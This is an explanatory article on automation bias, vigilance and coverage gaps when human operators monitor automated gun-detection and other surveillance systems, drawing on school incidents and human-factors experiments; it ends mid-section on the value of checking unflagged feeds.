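# Automation bias and coverage gaps in human monitoring of automated surveillance systems

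## How surveillance work is divided between software and operators

Automated surveillance uses software to examine feeds from cameras and other sensors and to alert a person when something may need attention. Schools, hospitals and transit agencies buy such systems to look for guns, and industrial plants have relied on automatic alarms for decades. The detector is the software or device that examines a feed and raises an alert. The operator is the person who watches the feeds or receives the alerts and decides whether to act.

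Dividing the work this way has two known weaknesses. First, operators tend to miss events that the detector does not report. This is sometimes due to automation bias, which is relying on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of searching for oneself. Other misses result from a coverage gap, which is a place, time or kind of event that people assume is monitored but that the detector cannot report. Second, operators tend to interpret unclear signals as harmless.

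### From an event to a response

A hypothetical school has forty cameras, twenty outdoors and twenty in the corridors, stairwells and cafeteria. It has bought gun-detection software and connected only the outdoor cameras to it. CBS News' *27J Schools incorporate AI system to detect guns* describes a similar arrangement in a Colorado district, where the detector runs only outside, in areas such as the parking lot and athletic fields. The district's director of safety said that nobody there watches the cameras around the clock.

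Help comes in response to a gun at this school only after a camera records it, the detector flags the image, an operator confirms it, and someone acts on the confirmation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) builds its guidance on guarding nuclear sites around a similar sequence. Detection begins when a sensor or a person picks up a possibly malicious act, and it is complete only when someone has assessed the cause of the alarm, so an alert that nobody has looked at is not yet a detection. Under the guidance, walls and locks help the response only through the delay they cause after the first detection, so they don't help if an event is missed early in the sequence.

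A surveillance system can first miss a threat at the camera. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville went into a restroom, then walked to the cafeteria and fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing one student and wounding another before shooting himself. The school had a working gun detector from Omnilert, a Virginia company, but it did not detect the gun. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), the gun was not visible from the cameras' locations. Omnilert made a narrower claim, that cameras were present but nobody brandished the weapon in view of those running gun detection. It now recommends switching detection on for every eligible camera. Omnilert's statement would be true if the gun was out of every camera's view, or if it was visible only to a camera not connected to the detector. The detector's output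 would be the same in either case, but the school would have to fix different things.

Detection software can miss a gun in front of a connected camera because it finds only certain kinds of event. In FOX 2's *Metro Detroit schools implement AI gun detection system to better protect students*, an executive of ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company that makes gun detection software, says its product finds brandished weapons and would not detect a concealed one. He defends this limit by saying that in past attacks the gun was usually out as the attacker entered the building. In Nashville, however, according to Omnilert, no camera running detection ever had a brandished gun in view.

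Operators can confirm a false alarm or dismiss a real threat. ZeroEyes sends flagged images to its own staff, who review them before anyone calls the police. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that both the software and the staff apparently mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. Dismissing a real gun as harmless may cause no lockdown and attract no news coverage, so press reports are a poor guide to how often it happens.

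Then someone has to act on what the operator decided. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, summarises a lawsuit over an incident outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. By the plaintiffs' account, Omnilert's software mistook a bag of crisps in a 16-year-old's hand for a gun. Someone cancelled the alert as false more than ten minutes before the police arrived, but the officers had not seen the cancellation. Eight of them ran at the boy and his three friends, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed all four. The same break in communication could also prevent police from learning that an operator had confirmed a real gun.

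These losses multiply. Suppose that at the invented school 80 of every 100 gun incidents happen in view of some camera, and half of those in view of a connected one. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of the guns it could flag, that operators confirm 95% of those, and that someone acts on 95% of the confirmations. The number of incidents that bring a response is then

100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 32.

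A perfect detector would raise the figure to 36, while connecting the indoor cameras to the existing detector would raise it to 65. A vendor could still truthfully quote 90%.

### Where the operator sits

The multiplication holds only if operators look at nothing except what the detector passes on. Some sites work that way, but at others operators also watch the feeds themselves, with or without a detector's help. The arrangement affects which mistakes operators are likely to make.

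In unaided watching, the operator monitors all the feeds without a detector. Automation bias cannot arise because there is no automated output to rely on, but attention is still a problem. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, asked 171 people, about half of them soldiers with experience of monitoring cameras, to watch simulated security footage. Afterwards, 66% failed to report an unexpected and clearly visible person in the part of the scene they were attending to. The US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on armoured-vehicle crews, describes people as not well suited to monitoring for infrequent signals. Unaided watching also encourages a habit of reading unclear signals as harmless, because the operator alone must decide whether a figure by the fence matters, and nearly all earlier figures did not.

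In cued watching, the operator still has the feeds, and the detector adds cues, which are alerts that also mark a place on the screen. This should be the safest way to work if the detector and the operator miss events independently. If the detector catches 90% of events and the operator catches 60%, for example, only 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% should then escape both. But a dim or cluttered picture is hard for software and people alike, so Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, model the two as observing partly correlated sources of noisy information. Operators who have learned to expect a cue may also stop searching where none appears, and so miss events that are visible on their screens. If they stop searching altogether, the pair catches at most the detector's 90%.

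In alert-only review, the operator sees nothing until the detector flags something. ZeroEyes told Undark that the screens in its operations centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun, and that its staff see no live feed. This protects privacy, as the company says, but it also means that staff cannot catch a gun the detector misses, however alert they are. Operators may still read unclear images as harmless, though the clarinet case shows that they can also err towards seeing a threat, as one might expect when a missed gun is so much worse than a needless lockdown. The Colorado safety director told CBS News that people are still making the decisions, but they can decide only about the images that reach them.

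One site can use several of these arrangements. At the invented school, the outdoor cameras are on alert-only review. The indoor cameras get unaided watching when a guard happens to glance at the monitors, and otherwise they only record footage for later review.

### Bainbridge's argument

When a detector is installed, someone still has to monitor it. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the first clear statement that automating routine work leaves people with the monitoring, which they do worst. The paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Parts of the argument were older, and Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 work on sustained attention and a 1980 paper by Wiener and Curry on the problems of automation.

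Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including checking that the automatic system is working. But attention studies indicate that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the system, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge doubts that the operator will, since people do not monitor equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy is to make operators keep a log, but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

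She sees a further and more serious problem in having operators check automation that the plant installed because it does the job better than they do. When a computer processes more variables more quickly than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. She concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" reports no experiment of its own, and its conclusion applies only partly to cameras. A person can check a flagged image, because recognising a gun in a photograph does not require keeping up with a computer. But no one can check all the unflagged images from forty cameras all day. Bainbridge also recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, but a gun detector that misses a gun gives no alert, just as it gives none for an empty car park.

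### Signal detection theory

An operator's miss does not by itself show why it happened. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes two possible reasons. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the theory applies to people, machines and the two working together, so the operator, the detector and the pair can all be measured on the same scale.

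Suppose an operator must decide whether each image shows a gun. If an image shows a gun, answering yes is a hit and answering no is a miss. If it shows a harmless object, such as a clarinet, answering yes is a false alarm and answering no is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of gun images that get a yes, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless images that get a yes. Subtracting these rates from 1 gives the miss rate and the correct rejection rate, respectively.

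The theory assumes that each image gives the operator some amount of evidence for a gun. Gun images give more on average, but the amount varies with the light, the angle and the operator's attention, so the two bell-shaped distributions overlap and some clarinets look more like guns than some guns do. The operator says yes when the evidence passes a cut-off, the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

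d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5, 93% becomes 1.5, and rates below 50% become negative. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, and a d′ of 0 means that the operator cannot tell guns from harmless objects. The value c is the position of the criterion relative to the point where the two curves cross. A positive c means a strict criterion, where the operator tends to answer no, and a negative c means a lax one. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of its sign.

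Three imaginary operators show how the measures work. Ana's figures are Stanislaw and Todorov's own example, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| Operator | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Ben | 69.1% | 6.7% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Cora | 69.1% | 30.9% | 1.0 | 0 |

For Ana, z(0.933) is 1.5 and z(0.309) is −0.5, so d′ = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0 and c = −½(1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5.

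Ben and Cora each miss 31% of the guns. Ben can tell guns from clarinets as well as Ana can, but he wants more evidence before he reports one. If his employer told him to report anything doubtful, he could match Ana's 93% hit rate, but his false alarms would rise to her level, more than four times his present number. Cora has trouble telling the objects apart, and could reach 93% only by flagging 69% of the harmless images. She needs a sharper picture, training, or perhaps a rest. People also tend to want more evidence when real events are rare, so a low hit rate on a quiet site may come from operators' caution about reporting, difficulty telling objects apart, or both.

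Confusing sensitivity with the response criterion can lead to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov describe quality inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has moved, and note that remedies for this would fail if the cause were reduced sensitivity. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) shows that the percentage of correct answers hides the difference, since two people can score 84% and 74% although both have a d′ of 2.0. He also warns against testing with only one kind of item, because someone who always says yes would get full marks on a test made up entirely of targets. A school makes this mistake when it tests its detector only by walking a replica gun past the cameras, which measures the hit rate but not the false alarm rate.

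According to Sorkin and Woods, people usually set a detector's criterion to give the best balance of hits and false alarms for the detector on its own. Their analysis shows that this setting is not the best one for the detector and operator together. The better setting depends on how the operator works and how much else the operator has to do. A lax detector misses fewer events but gives the operator more false alarms to sort through. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists adopted a similar division of labour without software, after a 1949 address drew attention to how often they disagreed about the same X-ray. They were instructed to go through all the images with a lax criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict one.

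The formula for d′ is unaffected by the criterion only if both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect, and researchers cannot test it from yes-or-no answers alone. d′ is also hard to estimate when events are rare. An operator who has seen three real guns and caught them all has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The common correction replaces that rate with (3 − 0.5)/3, or 83%, but this figure is more a convention than a measurement.

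Figures from working systems seldom allow anyone to calculate hit and false alarm rates. In KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*, a ZeroEyes executive says the company had sent its clients about 4,000 alerts so far that calendar year, and the company says more than 160 of them led to police apprehensions. These figures leave out every image that raised no alert, so they can't be used to work out how many guns the system missed. The roughly 4% of alerts that led to apprehensions is therefore not a hit rate, and the remaining 96% is not a false alarm rate. In an experiment, researchers know how many targets there were because they planted them.

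## What operators miss when they watch feeds without automated help

When researchers plant targets in surveillance footage, people watching without a detector miss many of them. The share missed ranges across experiments from about a sixth to about nine-tenths, depending partly on how many feeds people watch and whether they expect the event. These figures are the baseline for judging any claim that a detector makes operators less watchful.

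### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators failed to report signals late in their shifts. In the experiment he published in 1948, observers watched a pointer on a clock-like dial for two hours and reported its rare, irregular jumps. They caught fewer jumps as the session went on, and the decline became pronounced after about half an hour, according to Russell's *The Human Ceiling*, a white paper from the video analytics company Ambient.ai. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement.

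Unlike Mackworth's observers, guards don't know exactly what a signal will look like, and signals don't come often enough to count. *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance* (Marois, Lafond and Tremblay, 2026), a trial of a headset that alerts operators to cameras they have neglected, cites an estimate that an operator at a local police station might meet one critical incident every four days. At that rate, most participants in a two-hour experiment would see no incidents, so researchers include them far more often than they occur at work.

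Psychologists disagree about what causes the decrement. On one view, the task overloads people. Observers have to repeatedly compare what they see with an idea of the target and decide that nothing is there, and their capacity to do this runs down. Donald, in *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, similarly describes monitoring as a considerable demand on attention and working memory. On the other view, the task gives people too little to do and their minds wander. Näsholm and colleagues cite Surette, who argued that watching live cameras can be intensely boring.

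The best way to run a control room depends on whether operators miss events because they are overloaded or bored. Overloaded operators need fewer feeds, clearer pictures and more rest, but a quieter job might make bored operators worse at monitoring, because they need more to do.

Some evidence supports each view. In an experiment by Parasuraman and others, summarised by Näsholm and colleagues, people watched for someone reaching for or using a gun rather than a hairdryer. Detection fell over time when the picture was poor but not when it was clear. Boredom alone should have caused a fall in both cases, since a clear picture of the same scene is hardly more interesting than a blurred one.

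In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) found signs that people also disengage from a task that seldom needs them. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Each time it made a significant change to the speed, altitude, heading or flaps, they had to say whether the change went in the same direction as the one before. The gaps between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and people responded more slowly after longer gaps. They looked around the display less both after long gaps and late in the session, but blinks, eyelid opening and other eye measures distinguished the two states. Disengaging and tiring may therefore be separate processes, in which case both sides of the dispute are partly right. However, the experiment was small, and volunteers had to remember the previous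 change for longer when the gap was longer, which could explain some of the slowing.

Part of the decrement may also come from a stricter criterion rather than a loss of attention, as with the quality inspectors.

### Missing what is in plain view

Operators can also miss things in the first two minutes of a watch through inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected but clearly visible while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris asked 192 people to count the passes in a basketball video. A woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game, and 46% of the viewers did not notice.

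Näsholm and colleagues adapted this design for their camera experiment. The participants were 84 infantry soldiers with camera experience and 87 university students and staff without any. Each imagined being responsible for the security of an outdoor site and described aloud anything threatening, as if to a colleague on the ground. The footage showed a staged scene in an alley. A woman arrived with a bicycle, scuffled with three people and made an apparent drug deal with two of them while the third stole her bicycle.

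About 30 seconds into this scene, another woman appeared at the back of the picture for nine seconds and looked straight into the camera. For about half the participants, she put a parcel on the ground and left. For the rest, she wore a pirate hat and an eye patch and had a parrot on her shoulder. In a pilot test, all 20 people told to look for her found her, so she was not hard to see.

After the clip, participants answered a questionnaire. The researchers counted detections in the questionnaire and the recorded commentary twice, first accepting only a correct description and then accepting any mention of a figure in the background.

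| Measure | Missed the parcel | Missed the pirate | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, correct description | 55% | 79% | 66% |
| Questionnaire, any mention | 24% | 54% | 39% |
| Live commentary, correct description | 70% | 89% | 80% |
| Live commentary, any mention | 54% | 60% | 57% |

The strict and lenient counts differ because some participants saw someone but described her incorrectly, including one who reported a man with a saxophone. On three of the four measures, participants were significantly more likely to miss the pirate than the parcel, and Näsholm and colleagues conclude that people filter out what they don't expect. A guard looking for an abandoned bag has some chance of seeing one, but may be more likely to miss an unfamiliar kind of attack.

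The commentary is evidence against the possibility that people saw the woman and then forgot her, which the questionnaire alone could not rule out. Participants recorded the commentary while she was on the screen, so if forgetting were the explanation, more people should have mentioned her live than recalled her afterwards, but fewer did. Participants were also busy describing a theft and had been told to report only possible threats, so someone who saw the pirate could reasonably have said nothing. But a stranger leaving a parcel was just what the instructions asked for, and 54% of the people who had the chance to report her never mentioned anyone in the background.

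Experience made no significant difference. On the strict questionnaire count, 61% of the soldiers and 50% of the civilians missed the parcel, while 76% of the soldiers and 81% of the civilians missed the pirate. With about 40 people in each of these groups, a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Näsholm and colleagues also suggest that soldiers may learn what to look for in military footage without getting better at watching an alley. They describe another experiment, by Drew and colleagues, in which 83% of radiologists failed to report a gorilla in a series of chest scans despite their specialist knowledge.

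The length of the watch made no significant difference either. Some participants saw a clip of just under two minutes, while others first watched the alley for 42 minutes as 17 people walked through. Of those who saw the long clip, 52% missed the parcel and 85% missed the pirate, compared with 58% and 72% of those who saw the short one. This is weak evidence against the vigilance decrement, because each person had only one unexpected event to find, and the scuffle just before it could have regained the attention of anyone whose mind had wandered. But the misses in the short clip show that inattentional blindness can occur without a long watch, so frequent breaks are unlikely to eliminate it.

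### Professional operators over 90 minutes

The soldiers probably watched cameras for only four to eight hours a month. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, tested full-time operators. In the first stage, 42 operators watched a 90-minute video for four types of behaviour, and as a group they showed no vigilance decrement. In the second stage, the researchers added 31 novices and divided the operators into specialists and generalists by the type of surveillance they did at work. Novices and generalists showed a decrement, while specialists kept up their performance for the first hour and then improved.

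The first result is less reassuring than it sounds, because participants detected only half of the target behaviours across the study. A decrement is a decline from an operator's starting performance, so someone who misses half the events throughout doesn't show one. A strict criterion for reporting targets doesn't seem to explain the misses, because false alarms were high too. Participants probably had trouble telling the target behaviours from ordinary ones, even though they knew which behaviours to look for, unlike the people who missed the pirate.

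The specialists' improvement suggests that the right experience can protect against the decrement, but the researchers could not assign people to careers at random. Specialists may have been more motivated, or their employers may have picked them for being good at the work. A flat group average can also hide many individual lapses that happen at different times. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* likewise reports on 42 operators and 31 novices, who watched footage from heavy industry for 90 minutes. It found that people moved in and out of engagement with the task in individual ways.

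### How many screens one person can watch

Companies that sell video analytics often cite a fall in detection from 84% on nine monitors to 64% on sixteen. These figures come from an experiment that Tickner and Poulton published in *Ergonomics* in 1973, in which participants watched feeds from prison cameras for suspicious events. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) reports that participants also detected 83% of these events with four monitors. The companies' comparison omits this result, which suggests that adding screens doesn't reduce detection until somewhere beyond nine.

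According to Russell, this experiment is the source of the common guideline that one operator should watch no more than about sixteen feeds, and far fewer if there is a lot of movement. If so, the guideline allows an operator to watch sixteen feeds, the number at which participants missed more than a third of the events.

The number of screens is a rough measure of how hard monitoring is. In one of the five experiments in *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays*, by Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, the total amount of visual information accounted for the extra difficulty of displays with more scenes. So sixteen views of empty corridors could be easier to watch than four of a crowded station.

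Most control rooms have far more cameras than any of these experiments used. *Looking for trouble* cites a survey of 11 control rooms with between 27 and 520 cameras per operator. It also reports the eye movements of two police operators in Dundee, recorded for 15 minutes in each of three shifts. The room displayed about 100 feeds on a wall of 47 monitors, but both operators spent more than 90% of their time looking at a single monitor on which they called up one camera at a time. In two of the sessions, one of them never looked at the wall.

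The two operators chose cameras according to where they expected trouble, so they watched nightclubs closely at night and very little in mid-morning. Two people, one of whom had trained the other, cannot represent all operators. But if others work the same way, they will miss many events, however alert they are, because they are watching a different camera.

### The claim about 20 minutes

A second popular figure has a much weaker origin. Avigilon's *Enhancing Human Attention Span With Self-Learning Video Analytics* (2023), a white paper promoting the company's software, claims that guards miss up to 95% of all activity after 20 minutes of watching, and credits the figure to Green (1999).

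Mary Green, of Sandia National Laboratories, wrote a guide for the US National Institute of Justice that year. Russell quotes her statement that after 20 minutes "the attention of most individuals has degenerated to well below acceptable levels". Russell notes that Green gave no miss rate and that the statement rests on practitioner and laboratory experience. The US Government Accountability Office repeated it almost word for word in testimony in 2002, without adding new data.

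The percentages seem to have reached the industry by another route. In a 2015 discussion on IPVM, a trade site for video surveillance, an unnamed manufacturer quoted an article by Robert Moore, who cited a 2002 study in the magazine *Security Oz* as showing that observers overlook up to 45% of activity after 12 minutes and up to 95% after 22. Russell rejects these numbers because they have no traceable source, although they would help Ambient.ai make sales if they were true. No original study has turned up. A contributor to IPVM's *How Many Camera Views Can Be Effectively Monitored?* also could not find a source for the rule of nine or sixteen feeds for no more than 20 minutes, which people in the trade repeat as fact without knowing its origin.

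The numbers also fit badly with the measured results. Suppose events are spread evenly over a 90-minute video, and an operator misses none for the first 12 minutes, 45% for the next ten and 95% after that. That operator would catch about 23% of the events. Donald and colleagues found a detection rate of 50%, with no decline over time among the full-time operators as a group. The words "up to" allow for better results, but they make the figures useless for predicting what an ordinary guard will miss.

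### Comparing misses with and without a detector

A missed event in an automated control room is not by itself evidence of automation bias, because operators also miss events without automated help. Suppose a school connects its indoor cameras to a gun detector, and a guard who also watches the feeds misses a gun that the detector failed to flag. The guard might have trusted the software too much. But the guard might also have been following a fight in the same corridor or looking at another camera, and would then have missed the gun with no detector installed.

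Measuring the detector's effect requires a comparison group who watch the same footage without it. If unaided operators miss 50% of the events that the detector fails to flag, and operators with the detector miss 70% of them, the detector has raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points. Assuming that the detector never helps an operator catch an unflagged event they would otherwise have missed, about 50 of every 70 misses would have happened without it. The record of a single miss will rarely show whether the detector caused it.

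The comparison also has to use the same task. An automated control room that misses 40% of events looks bad compared with Tickner and Poulton's participants, who missed 16% with nine monitors, but good compared with Donald and colleagues' participants, who missed half.

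## Automation bias and automation complacency

Researchers have compared people with and without an automated aid mainly in simulated cockpits and control rooms, not with security cameras. They explain the results with two overlapping ideas. In automation bias, a person relies on a system's output or silence to reach a decision, instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. Automation complacency concerns how a person divides their attention over a whole watch, and means checking the system less often than its actual reliability warrants.

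### Two guards

Suppose the invented school connects its indoor cameras to the detector as well. One guard, Dana, has all the live feeds in front of her but looks at one only when the detector flags it. A student carries a gun down a corridor in plain view of a camera. The detector misses the gun, so Dana doesn't look at that feed and misses it too. She has made an omission error, which is failing to respond to an event because the automated system did not report it.

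Another guard, Emil, receives a gun alert from the cafeteria. He opens the live feed, which clearly shows a student holding a clarinet, but calls the police because of the alert. He has made a commission error, which means following a wrong alert or recommendation even though other available information contradicts it.

Dana's habit would be complacent even in a year without guns, provided the detector's miss rate is high enough to make an occasional look at the unflagged feeds worth her time. Emil may check every alert he gets and still be biased, because his mistake is in how he handles a picture that contradicts the alert. But either kind of error can involve bias or complacency. Dana also shows automation bias, since she takes the lack of an alert as proof that the corridor is safe. And if Emil had called the police without opening the feed, his commission error could have come from complacency.

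Researchers differ on which errors they attribute to automation bias and which to complacency. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of experiments, attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) counts omission errors, commission errors and slow responses as possible results of complacency, provided the person was monitoring too little. Papers can therefore use the same count of missed events to measure either automation bias or complacency.

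### The flight simulator experiment

The best-known comparison is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka's NASA report appears to describe the same experiment, since the design and error rates match.

Eighty students did some of the work of flying an airliner in a computer simulation. They used a joystick to keep a marker lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. According to Aviation Today, the researchers told both groups that the gauges were 100% reliable, and told the aided group that the aid was highly reliable but not infallible.

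Of the 100 events over about 67 minutes, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The gauges and map were always correct, so a student who checked them could have avoided every error.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of 6 events the aid did not report | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
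| Correct responses, out of 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid missed almost none of the six unreported events, so the aid probably caused more than nine-tenths of the aided group's misses. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but this looks like a slip, because her own average implies 59% and 65% is the commission error rate.) The experiment shows that an aid can cause misses, but not how many a gun detector would cause. An event came up every 40 seconds on average, and a needle in a red zone is easy to recognise. People watching security footage without an aid can miss half the events, which leaves fewer events that a detector could cause them to miss.

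Scoring was also more lenient for both groups on the six unreported events. Skitka counted any response to these events, even the wrong button, as a sign that the student had noticed, but counted only correct responses on the 88 events. This may be why the unaided students seem to do so much better on the six events than on the 88. The difference in scoring does not affect the comparison between the groups.

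The aid notified students of 94% of events, but on average they thought the figure was only 81%. They also underestimated how often its instructions were right, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. However, they reported this feeling after the session, and may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

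The aid still improved performance overall. Students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If they behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the gains and losses would balance when it was wrong on about a fifth of events, but they would probably notice the failures and rely on it less. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation, which helps when it works and hurts when it fails, to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Counting every event equally can also mislead a school, because one missed gun may matter more than many false alarms handled correctly.

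Professional pilots make the same kind of error. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display announced an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, although they said in a later questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. There was no comparison group. In a separate experiment, 75% of crews using a checklist that automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist.

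### Parasuraman and Manzey's model of attention

Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that the two overlap and that both result from how people distribute attention. They also proposed a model in which the person, the automated system and the situation all contribute to both.

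The process begins when an operator has other work to do. A guard who has to answer the phone, sign in visitors and watch the cameras will tend to focus on the phone and the visitors, because nobody else is dealing with them, and leave the cameras to the detector. Guards are more likely to do this if the detector is reliable or if they generally trust machines.

The guard then looks at the feeds less often or looks at them without taking much in. Usually nothing bad happens, because the detector is right or there is nothing to detect. Every quiet shift makes checking seem less necessary, so the guard checks less and less until the detector fails. If the guard discovers the failure, he or she trusts the detector much less and starts checking more again.

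An experiment published in 1993 by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh supports the first step. As Merritt and colleagues summarise it, people with several tasks monitored the automation worst when it was consistently highly reliable, but reliability made no difference to how well people monitored when that was their only task. A guard who only watches the screens should therefore be less prone to complacency, though still at risk of a vigilance decrement.

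Eye tracking shows that people who miss automation failures look less at the part of the screen where the automated task appears. But two attempts to solve the problem by moving that task to the centre of the screen failed, which suggests that people can have a display in front of them without attending to it.

Personality may matter too. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online about their attitudes to monitoring automation and how often they would check it in imaginary situations. The two sets of answers were moderately correlated. But the pilots' questionnaire is a reason for caution, because their answers about engine fires did not match what they had done.

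Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Based on their model, this may be because most practice takes place while the automation is working, so people get better at their tasks but also see more evidence that checking is unnecessary.

Seeing an aid fail during practice can make people less likely to accept its later mistakes. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 88 engineering students a fault-diagnosis aid that was set to make a mistake at the end of the session. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once, at the start. The trust of those who had seen the failure largely recovered over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking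 almost everything.

The researchers in the experiment made sure that participants found out when the aid was wrong. A school guard may never get this lesson, because probably nobody finds out when a gun detector misses a gun that a student carries in and out of a building without using.

### How people come to accept wrong advice

Wickens and colleagues compared the effects of wrong and missing advice from a diagnostic aid in a simulated process control task. The aid gave correct advice for several trials, then gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. Missing advice slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

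A school should not conclude that its gun detector's misses matter less than its false alarms. People who expect a diagnosis can notice when none arrives, but a gun detector is normally silent, so its silence gives no sign of a miss.

People may accept wrong advice without checking it, or they may check it, find evidence against it and discount that evidence. Manzey and colleagues found that people can also look directly at the contradicting evidence without taking it in.

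In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault set off an alarm, they had to identify the cause and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a fourth group worked without one. The aided students could check most diagnoses by clicking on two to four readings, and the researchers explicitly warned them to check.

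After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. The computer logged every click, and only seven of the 18 had skipped readings they needed. The other 11 had opened everything necessary to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the mistake had spent more time on each reading than usual, while those who accepted it had read at their normal speed.

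The second experiment, with the 88 students, tested whether people like those 11 had discounted the evidence or failed to notice it. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not checked all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they showed.
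- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Three of the four who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, but it had been much lower than normal. Manzey and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of attention and compare them to inattentional blindness. Expectation may also have influenced what the students saw or remembered. Only four of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked.

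Eleven people are too few to show how common each kind of mistake is. Discounting may also have been rare because the readings contradicted the aid so plainly. An operator looking at a blurred picture can more easily decide that the software must have seen something.

Looking without seeing is hard to detect when auditing an alert centre. A log may show that the operator watched the live feed for eight seconds before confirming an alert, but it can't show that the operator would have noticed a clarinet. Time was a better clue in the first experiment, where students who noticed the conflict took longer than they normally did. An operator who confirms every alert at the same speed may therefore not be examining the pictures.

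### Is it a mistake to watch a reliable system less?

Defining complacency requires a standard for how much checking is enough. In their 2000 paper *Attention and Complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers had accused operators of complacency without such a standard. Even an operator who divides their attention perfectly will miss some events, because nobody can look everywhere at once.

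Consider what a look at an unflagged feed is worth. If *r* is the chance that an event is in progress there, *h* is the detector's hit rate, *q* is the chance that the operator recognises the event, and *V* is the value of catching it, then

value of a look = r × (1 − h) × q × V.

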